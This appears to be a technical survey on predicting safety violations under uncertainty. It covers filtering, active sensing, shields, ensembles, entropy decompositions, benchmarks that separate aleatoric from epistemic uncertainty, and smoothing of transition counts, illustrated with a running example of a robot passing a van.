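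The third objection is moral, because a company might get its ignorance counted as chance by refusing to buy a second camera. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's wording partly guards against this, since a company that knows a second camera would help does see a possibility of reducing the uncertainty. But the monitor as built cannot reduce it, so an honest label has to state the means available, as in "irreducible with one forward camera".

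Once we state which observations the robot can make, we can replace the label with a measurable quantity, the amount of the 0.0144 that the robot could remove before it has to act. This amount is 0 with the fixed camera, 0.0062 on average with one reading of the motion sensor, and the full 0.0144 with a clear view behind the van. This version of the distinction withstands all three objections because it depends on the stated observations and not on how the modeller wrote down the problem.

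### Exact filtering

The most direct way to handle state uncertainty is to compute the belief exactly. Skurka and colleagues show that this produces the ideal monitor when the system is a known hidden Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the present one and each state has fixed probabilities for each observation. The computation can be fast. In one of their benchmarks, a robot observes another robot's position, with a model of 2,161 states. A filter on a learned model of this kind took 1.8 milliseconds per prediction.

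Filtering has to keep the whole belief. Skurka and colleagues criticise an earlier method as too imprecise under uncertainty because it keeps only the most likely state. At the van, the most likely state is that nobody is there, which has a risk of 0, so such a monitor would give no warning until it received a report of movement.

Exact filtering becomes computationally demanding when the model lacks some of the probabilities. Junges and colleagues separate three cases. If the model has no probabilities, the monitor tracks the set of states that fit the observations and reports the highest risk among them. In their runway example, suppose the sensor places the vehicle on the right, then in the middle, then on the left. The set still includes a state in which the vehicle is in the middle and the plane is at its closest, so the monitor has to report the risk of that state. If the model has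 all its probabilities, the monitor tracks one belief. If it has probabilities for only some behaviour, the monitor must track a set of beliefs, and the memory this takes can grow exponentially. Instead of tracking beliefs, Junges and colleagues unroll the model along the recorded observations and compute the highest conditional probability of ending in a bad state, which takes polynomial time.

All of this requires a model that lists the right states and, for a single exact belief, the right probabilities.

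### Choosing which sensor to read

A filter uses whatever observations arrive, but a monitor that can choose its observations can pick ones that reduce state uncertainty. Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, train a monitor to do this under a limited budget. The monitor tries to minimise its uncertainty about whether the system will be unsafe at any time in the next *k* steps. They measure this uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when yes and no are equally likely.

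At the van, the predicted violation probability of 0.06 has an entropy of 0.33 bits. One reading of the motion sensor lowers this to 0.26 on average, and a clear view behind the van would lower it to 0.18. The remaining 0.18 bits come from the pedestrian's own unpredictability. Choosing observations to reduce uncertainty about future safety, rather than about the state in general, avoids wasted sensing. For example, a sensor that identified the van's owner would reduce uncertainty about the surroundings but would not change the violation probability.

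The test takes place in a simulated building with 45 locations. A robot carries a sensitive reagent from one laboratory to another while two obstacles wander at random. The robot breaks the rule if it crashes or reaches the second laboratory before the first. The monitor cannot see positions, but at each of 30 steps it may query one of ten proximity sensors. Each sensor covers one to four locations and misses a target 15% of the time. Switching to another sensor costs 10 units, keeping the current one costs 5, and making no query is free.

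Udupa and Fu compare the trained monitor with one that chooses sensors at random and with an oracle that sees the true state. They use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

| Horizon | Random queries | Trained monitor | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 5 steps | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 |
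| 15 steps | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 |

At every horizon tested, the trained monitor closed 69% to 75% of the gap between random queries and the oracle, and it used slightly less sensing than the random monitor.

The oracle has no state uncertainty, so its score estimates outcome uncertainty. That score is 8% of the random monitor's at a horizon of one step and 56% at fifteen steps. In this example, better sensing therefore helps most at short horizons, and chance accounts for a growing share of the error at longer ones. Udupa and Fu tested only one simulated building with known probabilities, and random querying is a weak baseline. A simple rule, such as querying the sensor nearest the robot's probable position, might also have closed part of the gap.

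### Tracking only what is possible

Sometimes designers know which events can happen but not how probable they are. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, use shields for this case. A shield is a filter that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. It tracks only the support of the belief (the set of states with a probability above zero). After each action and observation, the new set contains every state that the agent could have reached from the old set and where it could have made that observation. The shield then allows an action only if, whichever of these states the agent is in, the action keeps it out of unsafe states and out of states from which it might be unable to avoid them.

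Carr and colleagues tested this on agents learning by trial and error in four simulated grid worlds. In one, a rover with noisy position and battery sensors had to cross a grid without running out of energy. Unshielded agents committed an average of 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterwards, while shielded agents committed none in either phase. After learning, shielded agents also reached their goals in 95% of runs, compared with 40% for unshielded agents.

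Large problems are difficult because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states. Carr and colleagues split the problem into regions, compute a shield for each and allow only actions that every regional shield permits. For a maze with 401 states, computing a single shield had not finished after 100,000 seconds, while the regional shields took 1,605 seconds. However, regional shields slowed progress towards the goal. During learning, 75% of runs succeeded with regional shields, compared with 90% with a single shield.

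A shield of this kind would never let the robot pass the van. Both readings of the motion sensor are possible with or without a pedestrian, so the set always contains both states, however small the probability of a pedestrian becomes. The method suits rules that the agent can always satisfy by choosing its actions carefully, but it works poorly where some risk is unavoidable. Its guarantee also depends on a complete list of possible transitions. Carr and colleagues warn that a shielded agent may break the rule if the list differs from reality, for example because the model leaves out a loose trolley.

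### Learning the risk from the history

A designer can also skip the belief and train a predictor that turns recent observations directly into a risk. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to insulin dosing in simulated diabetes patients. The controller reads blood glucose every three minutes but cannot measure meals or insulin that has yet to take effect. It uses the last 24 minutes of readings and doses to predict a near-term risk for each possible next dose. It rejects doses with a predicted risk above 0.25 and chooses the remaining dose with the highest value.

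They compared the learned controller with a planner that maintains a full belief, using ten adult and ten adolescent virtual patients over 14 days. The learned controller kept adults' glucose in the healthy range 82.0% of the time, against 74.4% for the planner, and adolescents' glucose in range 71.6% of the time, against 56.9%. It also took 144 seconds of computing time for the adults, while the planner took 1,351. But under the learned controller, adults' glucose was dangerously low 4.2% of the time, compared with 1.9% under two other learning methods. In adolescents, the planner did slightly better than the learned controller on this measure (10.0% against 11.2%).

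Liu and colleagues report an average error of only 0.0055 in their predicted risks. They measured this error against a risk computed with the same formula from the glucose values that followed, not against how often harm occurred. The result shows that the controller forecasts glucose well over a few minutes, but not that a predicted risk of 0.25 means a 25% chance of harm.

Skurka and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Given the same amount of data, a regression that learned risk directly from observations could not match the ideal monitor, whereas monitors built on a learned model of the states came close to it on most of the smaller benchmarks. The regression was much faster, at 0.003 milliseconds per prediction. The two results are probably compatible, because Skurka and colleagues gave their learner the correct list of states and possible transitions, which is easier to write for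 two robots on a grid than for human digestion.

Direct learning has another drawback that does not show up in either comparison. With a belief of 0.2, the robot can split its uncertainty into an aleatoric part of 0.042 and an epistemic part of 0.0144. If it learns the average of 0.06 directly, it cannot tell from that number that looking behind the van would change the prediction.

### Why an ensemble can miss a hidden car

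Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several models separately on the same task, called an ensemble, and treating their disagreement as a sign of ignorance. Haklidir (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, shows how this can fail when the ignorance concerns a hidden state.

The study trained a simulated car to drive in dense motorway traffic. A teacher program received data on every vehicle, while the student program that would do the driving received only noisy, incomplete data on its own car and the four nearest vehicles. At each step, each vehicle had a 10%, 25% or 50% chance of being missing from the student's data, depending on the difficulty level. Five small neural networks predicted the student's next observation. When their predictions disagreed, the student was to imitate the teacher more closely, on a scale from 0.01 to 0.5.

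The mechanism barely operated. At the hardest level, the strength of imitation stayed clearly above its minimum for only about 2,800 of the 50,000 training steps. Haklidir attributes this to the networks' prediction targets. A hidden vehicle appeared as zeros in both the inputs and the targets, so all five networks could learn to predict zero, and their predictions agreed.

At the hardest level, Haklidir repeated each method with three random starting points. The scores reward speed and lane-keeping and penalise collisions.

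| How closely the student imitated the teacher | Average score | Worst of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by ensemble disagreement | 89.2 | 72.5 |
| Constant, 0.01 | 96.2 | 55.6 |
| Constant, 0.1 | 105.6 | 74.7 |
| Steady decline from 0.5 to 0.01 | 116.5 | 103.3 |
| No teacher | 75.2 | 61.7 |

A fixed timetable that used no measure of uncertainty beat the ensemble on both counts. The hidden vehicles were dangerous. With imitation held at 0.01, the collision rate rose from 17.8% at the easiest level to 26.7% at the hardest.

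The proposed mechanism is convincing, but the experiment only partly supports it. Imitation also fell to its minimum at the easier levels, and fell faster there, so hidden vehicles cannot be the only reason for the drop. Each vehicle's visibility was also redrawn at every step, so with three steps of history, even a vehicle with a 50% chance of being hidden is missing from all three only one time in eight. Haklidir did not test the harder case of a van that blocks the view for several seconds.

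Haklidir proposes training the networks to predict the full state, including the hidden vehicles, but does not test this. It may not be enough, because the networks minimise squared error, which leads them to predict the average over all the states that fit the observations. At the van, with enough data, all five would predict 0.2 pedestrians and agree again. They would disagree about the hidden state only while data were scarce. The prediction would still show the uncertainty, since 0.2 is neither 0 nor 1, but a monitor that looked only at disagreement would miss it.

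## Measuring the two kinds separately

In Haklidir's experiment, five networks agreed about vehicles that none of them could detect, so their agreement was no evidence about the danger. Disagreement between models is a better guide to model uncertainty, doubt about which probabilities are correct. From here on, the robot's step-out rate of 0.3 is again an estimate, as it was for the two robots that estimated it from 8 and 998 recorded pedestrians. Both robots report the same violation probability at the van. A monitor could also report one number for chance and one for ignorance, and researchers have proposed many ways to compute them.

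### Splitting the entropy

The usual method relies on entropy, the measure of unpredictability that Udupa and Fu used for choosing sensors. For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, it is

h(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

For a step-out probability of 0.3, the entropy is 0.881 bits.

Let θ be the step-out rate and *m* the mean of the robot's second-order distribution over θ. The split then takes three steps:

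1. Compute h(*m*), the entropy of the averaged prediction. This is the total uncertainty about the next pedestrian.
2. Compute h(θ) for every possible rate and average the results, weighting each rate by its plausibility. This is the entropy that the robot expects would remain if somebody told it the true rate, so it represents aleatoric uncertainty.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The difference is the mutual information between the outcome and the rate, and it represents epistemic uncertainty.

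A short derivation shows what the difference measures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Between the prediction for a known rate θ and the averaged prediction *m*, it is

θ log₂(θ / *m*) + (1 − θ) log₂((1 − θ) / (1 − *m*))

When this divergence is averaged over θ, the terms containing log θ and log(1 − θ) give minus the average of h(θ). Since the average of θ is *m*, the other terms give h(*m*). The average divergence is therefore h(*m*) minus the average of h(θ), which is the epistemic part. A divergence cannot be negative, so the epistemic part cannot be negative either. It is zero only when a single rate remains plausible.

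| | No records | 8 pedestrians | 998 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean step-out rate | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total uncertainty (bits) | 1 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.721 | 0.814 | 0.881 |
| Epistemic part | 0.279 | 0.068 | 0.0007 |

With *n* recorded pedestrians, the epistemic part is roughly 0.72 / (*n* + 3) bits, so doubling a long record about halves it. This approximation comes from a series expansion of the logarithm. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits Smith and Gal with showing that the leading term of mutual information is proportional to the variance of the predicted probabilities. Splitting the variance of the outcome, as with the hidden pedestrian, therefore usually gives similar results. For the first robot, the outcome variance of 0.21 splits into 0.191 from chance and 0.019 from ignorance.

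The aleatoric estimate of 0.814 bits may be inaccurate because the first robot is unsure of the true rate. If the rate is 0.3, the uncertainty due to chance is 0.881 bits, and the robot underestimates it. If the rate is 0.1, the uncertainty due to chance is 0.469 bits, and the robot overestimates it. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that the averaged entropy is a learner's current best guess at the aleatoric uncertainty, and is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true value. Uncertainty about the rate therefore affects both the aleatoric and the epistemic estimates.

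### Estimators of chance

A monitor that works from camera pictures cannot keep a separate tally of pedestrians for every possible picture, so it usually relies on a neural network, which generalises from similar inputs. The simplest estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of the network's output. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to what happened. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the output approaches the frequency of the event among similar inputs, but with less data it also reflects the network's mistakes.

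For a continuous quantity such as braking distance, a network can output a mean and a variance, and learn a larger variance where the measurements scatter more. An engineer can train several such networks and use the average of their variances as the aleatoric estimate and the variance of their means as the epistemic one. This is Kendall and Gal's scheme. The learned variance is unreliable far from the training data. Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022) found in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* that models may output a constant there.

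Some methods predict the full range of a plan's consequences instead of their average. *Reinforcement Learning under State and Outcome Uncertainty* (Preuett, Zhang and Ahmad, 2026) does this under partial observability. For each plan, its planner stores a separate distribution of future rewards for each possible state, then mixes these distributions according to its belief about the state. Because the planner stores the distributions separately, an engineer could still tell outcome uncertainty from state uncertainty. In two very small test problems, the planner's average rewards closely matched those of a standard planner. It assumes that the transition probabilities are correct, so it cannot represent model uncertainty.

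### Estimators of ignorance

The Beta distributions for the two robots came from applying Bayes' rule to one unknown rate. A Bayesian neural network applies the same rule to all the weights of a network, so its predictions vary across the weight settings that fit the data. Exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so engineers approximate it. The Laplace approximation, for example, fits a bell curve around the trained weights, using the curvature of the error there. Dropout sampling needs even less computation. It runs one trained network many times with randomly chosen parts switched off and treats the spread of the answers as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

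The members of an ensemble usually differ only in their random starting points. Suppose five of them predict step-out rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.881 bits, the five members' entropies average 0.809, and the epistemic part is 0.073 bits, close to the first robot's. If all five predicted 0.3, the epistemic part would be zero, whether they agreed because they had plenty of data or because they all made the same mistake. Wimmer and colleagues add that ensembles rarely have more than five to ten members, so they miss some plausible predictions.

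Ensemble disagreement can still be useful for safety. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train an ensemble to predict how a simulated machine moves, then train a safety filter inside that learned model. The filter must avoid both failures and situations where the ensemble's epistemic entropy exceeds a threshold. The controller explores within the remaining region, the new data reduce the disagreement there, and the permitted region grows with each round. On two simulated tasks, a cart balancing a pole and a walking robot, this method produced at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than established methods. The filter protects the real system only to the extent that the learned model is accurate where the ensemble agrees.

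Gaussian processes assume that similar inputs have similar outputs, so their uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Evidential networks use a single network to output the parameters of a second-order distribution directly. Given a picture, for example, such a network would output the 3 and 7 of the first robot's Beta distribution. Some methods ignore the prediction and measure how far the network's internal representation of an input is from those of the training examples, as detectors of unfamiliar input also do.

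| Estimator | Part | What raises the estimate | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Aleatoric | Similar inputs with different outcomes | Include the network's own errors |
| Learned variance | Aleatoric | Scattered measurements | Unreliable far from the data |
| Distribution of future rewards | Aleatoric | Varied consequences of a plan | Takes the model as correct |
| Bayesian network | Epistemic | Many weight settings that fit the data | Errors in the prior or the approximation |
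| Dropout sampling | Epistemic | Answers that change when parts are off | Spread also depends on the chosen dropout rate |
| Ensemble | Epistemic | Disagreement between members | Errors and hidden states that all members share |
| Gaussian process | Epistemic | Distance from the training inputs | Features that make new inputs look like old ones |
| Evidential network | Epistemic | Little predicted evidence | No training example shows how wide the distribution should be |
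| Distance from the data | Epistemic | Unusual inputs | Familiar inputs with poorly known probabilities |

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested these estimators on tasks with known correct answers, because nobody knows the correct answers for real data. They kept the inputs of 13 real data tables, such as chemical measurements of wine, and generated the outcomes from random functions with known noise. They could then calculate what an ideal learner would still not know after seeing the training data. Combining the 13 tables with three families of functions, four noise patterns and two ways of sampling the inputs gave 312 tasks, on which they ran 17 methods.

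Each method's score was the rank correlation between its estimates and the true uncertainties, which is 1 if both put the inputs in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Two methods built on Gaussian processes did best, while an evidential network and a network trained to predict its own error did worst.

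Every method's epistemic estimates tracked the spread of the ideal learner's distribution more closely than they tracked the method's own expected excess error, which also includes its bias. A network too simple for the task can settle on a wrong answer with low estimated epistemic uncertainty, so a small estimate does not prove that a prediction is accurate.

In a second experiment, Wizgall and colleagues compared blind spots by training the methods on white wines and using their epistemic estimates to pick out red ones. Distance from the training data identified red wines almost perfectly, scoring 0.98, where guessing would score 0.5. When they compared only red and white wines equally far from the training data, the distance measure's score fell to 0.54. Ensembles then did best, at 0.67, because their members disagreed more about the unusual combinations of properties in the red wines.

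### Two plausible rates or all of them

Suppose a robot's records rule out every step-out rate except 0 and 1 and leave those two equally plausible. The average prediction is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Either rate would make the outcome certain, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value. The robot with no records has the same total uncertainty but only 0.279 bits of mutual information, so by this measure the robot that has ruled out almost every rate has more epistemic uncertainty.

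Wimmer and colleagues consider this backwards. They list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have, including that it should be highest when every rate is equally plausible. An ICLR blog post describes the resulting dispute as one between a school that measures how much the plausible models disagree and a school that measures how many there are. According to the post, a measure with the properties Wimmer and colleagues propose would be close to zero for the two-rate robot.

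That reading is doubtful because another property on their list implies the opposite. This property requires that epistemic uncertainty not fall when plausibility moves outward while the mean stays the same. Moving all the plausibility from an even spread to the endpoints 0 and 1 is such a change, so the two-rate robot must be at least as uncertain as the robot with no records, which already has the maximum. Someone who wants to count plausible models has to reject that property.

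Mutual information measures how much the robot's prediction of the next outcome would improve if it knew the rate. A count of plausible rates measures how much of the range the records have excluded, which may interest an engineer who wants to know what a test programme has achieved. Mutual information is usually the relevant measure for a monitor that predicts violations. Seeing a single pedestrian step out would tell the two-rate robot which rate is correct, but it would move the estimate of the robot with no records only from 0.5 to 2/3. A score near zero for the two-rate robot would not reflect how much it could learn from one observation.

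Defining epistemic uncertainty as mutual information also conflicts with the common definition of it as the uncertainty that more training data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that no classification can satisfy both definitions. For the covered coin, the mutual information is one bit, but further tosses would not reduce it.

### When the two estimates move together

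If the epistemic and aleatoric estimates always rise and fall together, the second adds nothing to the first. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested for this on two image datasets, ImageNet (1,000 categories) and the smaller CIFAR-10 (ten categories). They reimplemented 19 methods, started every ImageNet method from the same type of pretrained network, and ran each method with five random seeds. Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, so the entropy split applies to them.

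For each of the twelve, they ranked the images by the aleatoric estimate and by the epistemic estimate and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. ICLR Blogposts gives the range for the same study as 0.8 to 0.999. The two estimates also performed about equally well at detecting unfamiliar images and at predicting disagreement between human labellers.

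Mucsányi and colleagues recognised that some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is real. Ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data, so models also have higher epistemic uncertainty about them. The researchers put this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less and attributed the rest to the decomposition. As evidence, they found that the correlation fell to 0.15 when they paired an ordinary network's entropy with a measure of distance from the training data. However, the distance measure had an advantage on unfamiliar images because they had tuned it on image corruptions of the same severity as those in the test.

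Later work has confirmed some of the high correlations. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), a Bayesian network's estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.91. But de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues dispute that a high correlation shows a failure to separate the two kinds. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024, revised 2026), they argue that if the true uncertainties occur together, accurate estimates of them must correlate too. They recommend changing one kind of uncertainty at a time and checking whether the estimate of the other stays the same.

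One experiment varied the share of the data used for training from 1% to 100%, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. Another shuffled the labels of 0% to 100% of the training examples, which should mainly raise aleatoric uncertainty. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the entropy split's epistemic estimate passed the test, with a correlation of only 0.015 with the changes due to shuffled labels. Its aleatoric estimate failed, with a correlation of 0.947 with the changes due to the amount of data.

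On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate usually rose as the training data grew. The robots show a similar effect on a small scale. The aleatoric part rises from 0.814 bits at 8 pedestrians to 0.881 bits at 998, although the mean rate stays the same.

Pretraining made the two kinds of uncertainty harder to separate. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned the members of an ensemble from one set of pretrained weights, the epistemic estimates became very small, and their overall measure of failed separation (0 for a perfect method) rose from 0.332 to 0.545. This matters for practical monitors because engineers often save money by fine-tuning an existing network. Network size may have a similar effect, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites earlier findings that epistemic estimates can vanish as networks grow.

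Two benchmarks from the summer of 2026 measured the true correlation. In the tasks of Wizgall and colleagues, whose team includes Mucsányi, the ideal learner's epistemic spread and the true noise had an average rank correlation of 0.42. For most methods, the estimates of the two had a correlation between 0.33 and 0.57, at most 0.15 too high, but for one method it was 1.00. The excess was larger when the target also included the method's own bias. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that the problem is less severe than the 2024 study suggested, at least for the spread. Their tasks were regressions on small tables, so the results may not carry over to image classifiers.

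*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) used real images with many human labels each, including 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with about fifty labels each. It treated the distribution of human labels as the true probabilities. It defined aleatoric uncertainty as the error that a perfect predictor would still make, and epistemic uncertainty as the actual predictor's extra error. On CIFAR-10, these true values had a rank correlation of 0.87, not far below the 0.93 or more that Mucsányi and colleagues found between estimates on the same dataset. The two figures come from different networks and definitions, but the 0.87 makes it hard to treat 0.93 as proof that the estimates fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet remain more worrying, because the estimated share of unavoidable error is much lower there.

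### Methods that separate them better

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) proposes computing the two estimates with non-overlapping sets of parameters instead of deriving both from one predictive distribution. One set is trained to predict avoidable error, and the other is trained to predict how much human labellers disagree. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) takes a similar approach. On a dataset with several labels per text, its aleatoric estimate correlated at 0.785 with the disagreement between labellers, while its epistemic estimate, the variance across an ensemble, tracked prediction errors.

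These methods learn from disagreement between people who labelled the same example. Violation records rarely contain several outcomes for the same crossing, because each crossing happens only once. A designer would have to group similar crossings or replay them in a simulator, and any error in the grouping or the simulator would carry over into the aleatoric estimate.

A low correlation is also a questionable target. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation between the two estimates on three regression datasets and treats values closer to zero as better separation. But if the true correlation in such tasks is around 0.42, a correlation of zero is too low. Wizgall and colleagues also found that the methods with the least excess correlation did not have the most accurate estimates.

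### Starting from the decision

Since so many quantities go by the same two names, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose to replace the names. They point out that researchers have used "aleatoric" for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the averaged entropy of a model's predictions, and the entropy that a model would still have after endless data. These can all differ. Their alternative begins with a decision:

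1. List the possible actions and the loss that each would cause under each outcome.
2. Find the action with the lowest expected loss under the current prediction. That lowest expected loss is the uncertainty.
3. Specify what new data would arrive and how the model would learn from it, then work out the lowest expected loss afterwards. The average decrease is the reducible part, and the rest is irreducible.

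Variance and entropy are special cases. If the action is to report a number and the loss is the squared error, the uncertainty is the variance. If the action is to report a probability and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, the uncertainty is the entropy.

In the van example, suppose the probability that a pedestrian is there is exactly 0.2, slowing down has a loss of 1 and always prevents a violation, and a violation has a loss of 20. Driving on has an expected loss of 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, so both robots slow down. If a violation has a loss of only 10, driving on has an expected loss of 0.6, and both drive on. Violation losses of 20 and 10 correspond to the alarm thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10. Now suppose each robot could learn the exact step-out rate before choosing.

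| | Violation costs 20 | Violation costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best action now | Slow down | Drive on |
| Expected loss now | 1 | 0.6 |
| Expected loss if the first robot knew the rate | 0.870 | 0.587 |
| Expected loss if the second robot knew the rate | 1.000 | 0.600 |

For the first robot, the reducible part is 0.130 at a cost of 20 and 0.013 at a cost of 10, although its mutual information is 0.068 bits in both cases. The reducible part is larger at a cost of 20 because the robot's plausible rates often fall below 0.25, where driving on becomes the better choice. At a cost of 10, slowing down becomes the better choice above 0.5, which the plausible rates seldom exceed. The second robot gains practically nothing at either cost.

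Bickford Smith and colleagues also warn against treating mutual information as the amount by which more data will reduce uncertainty, because it is an estimate that relies on the model's beliefs. For the first robot, the estimated reduction from learning the rate is 0.068 bits. The actual reduction is 0.412 bits if the true rate is 0.1, but if the true rate is 0.5, uncertainty rises by 0.119 bits. In their simulations with simple models, the estimate was often far off when data were scarce but improved as data accumulated. Mutual information still worked better than total entropy for choosing which examples to label next. They explain this by saying that it tracks how much a model will learn about its parameters from the next few labels, which is what matters for that task.

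Their proposal requires the designer to assign a numerical loss to a violation, which is contentious for injuries. The designer must also predict what future data would look like, usually with the same model whose epistemic uncertainty is being measured. In practice, they advise against relying on the infinite-data split and prefer to estimate the benefit of a limited amount of new data. If one monitor serves several operators with different thresholds, a single loss-based score is not enough, and the monitor would have to give each operator enough information to do the calculation.

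### The case for keeping the labels

The labels are especially unstable for agents that interact with people, where Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argue in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) that the strict split breaks down. If a chatbot does not understand a request, nothing in the conversation so far can remove its uncertainty, but asking a question could. As with the robot's fixed camera, labeling the uncertainty requires stating what the agent can observe before it has to act.

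With that statement, the labels can help decide what a system should do next. De Jong and colleagues give the example of a system that is unsure what a photograph shows. If the object is in plain view but unfamiliar, a person may recognise it. If something blocks the view, asking a person to look at the same picture is pointless, and the system should take another one. A total uncertainty score would be equally high in both cases.

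Paplhám and colleagues add a mathematical argument. They consider a predictor that may decline to answer, and an operator who limits both its average error on the cases it accepts and the avoidable part of that error. They prove that the best rule is to decline whenever

(1 − λ) × aleatoric + λ × epistemic

exceeds a threshold, where λ lies between 1/2 and 1 and depends on the two limits. At 1/2 only the total matters, and at 1 only the epistemic part does. Any value in between requires both quantities, so a monitor that reports only their sum cannot suit every operator.

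The theorem is a reason to want separate estimates, but it holds for the true quantities, and current estimates are much less useful. On the two datasets where the total and the avoidable error ranked images most differently, the typical method's best combination of its two estimates was only 4% and 9% closer to the optimal rule than its better single estimate. Both combinations remained far from optimal.

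The labels can also be useful without agreement on their exact definitions. *JUCAL* emphasises what the competing definitions have in common. ICLR Blogposts criticises the split but accepts both words as long as authors define exactly what they mean. For the first robot, such a definition could read: "epistemic uncertainty of 0.068 bits about whether a pedestrian steps out, measured as mutual information with the step-out rate, after 8 recorded pedestrians".

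## Probabilities learned from few observations

The two robots at the van had a single rate to learn. A monitor for a whole system may need to learn thousands of rates, one for each way the system can move from one situation to another, and records rarely cover them all equally well. The designer may know every kind of situation that can arise and still have almost no data on some of them.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, measured how uneven the evidence can be by testing an object detector on BDD100K, a public collection of driving images. The detector found 16,101 of the 24,650 people in the images, or 65%. In clear daylight it also found 65%, but in fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22, so the overall figure, though very precise, is quite wrong for those conditions.

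Sorting the records by weather and light removes that error but leaves only 22 observations for fog, so the estimate now depends on what the engineer assumed beforehand. A pessimistic starting guess of 10% gives an estimate of 21.7%, and an optimistic one of 90% gives 28.3%. The same change in the starting guess moves the estimate for clear daylight by 0.04 percentage points. The data also contain one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, so the raw detection frequency there is 0%. One truck is too little evidence to conclude that the detector never finds trucks in fog at night.

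### Counting transitions

In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present one, and each possible move has a fixed probability. To estimate these probabilities, an engineer records many runs and divides the number of times each move occurs by the total number of moves from the same state. In *ProbGuard*'s example of a simulated household robot, the records contain 184 moves from the state in which the robot is in the kitchen with the stove off. The robot turned the stove on in 31 of them, so that move gets a probability of 31/184, or 16.85%.

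An invented, simplified version of this example shows how a violation probability follows from the counts. The rule is that the robot must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The chain has four states: cooking, away with the stove on, away too long, and finished. Suppose the records contain 100 moves from cooking, of which 80 led to finished and 20 to away. Of the 20 moves from away, 18 led back to cooking and 2 led to away too long, which is a violation. Write *c* and *a* for the probability that the robot will eventually break the rule, starting from cooking and from away:

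*c* = 0.2 × *a*

*a* = 0.1 + 0.9 × *c*

The solution is *c* = 0.024 and *a* = 0.122. For a limited horizon, the monitor applies the same equations step by step instead of solving them. Starting from cooking, the violation probability is 0.020 within two moves and 0.0236 within four. Larger chains work the same way, with one equation for each state. The answer can be no more reliable than the counts, and here it depends on two violations in twenty absences.

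### Transitions nobody has seen

Now suppose the robot came back in time after all 20 absences. The estimated probability of staying away too long is then 0/20, so the equations give a violation probability of zero in every state, and the monitor would never raise an alarm.

Smoothing prevents this by adding a constant α to the count of every possible move:

probability = (count + α) / (visits + α × number of possible next states)

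With α = 1, the move from away to away too long gets a probability of 1/22, or 0.045. The violation probability rises from zero to 0.057 for a robot that is away and to 0.012 for one that is cooking. *ProbGuard* applies α only to moves that its designers consider possible. A car cannot reach its destination after a collision, for example, so that move keeps a probability of zero.

*Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) traces the rule of adding one to Laplace and notes that it matches the Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior. The two robots at the van used this rule, since their mean of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) is its formula for two possible outcomes. A related method adds 1/2 instead of 1. In the kitchen example, this roughly halves the two violation probabilities, to 0.030 and 0.006, using the same records.

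The estimate also depends on how many next states are listed as possible. If a state has 30 possible next states and the robot went to the same one on all 10 recorded visits, adding one to each count gives a total probability of 29/40, or 72.5%, to moves the robot never made. Smoothing correctly avoids giving a possible event zero probability, but when data are thin, the probability it assigns instead depends mostly on the designer's choices.

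### How ProbGuard describes an agent

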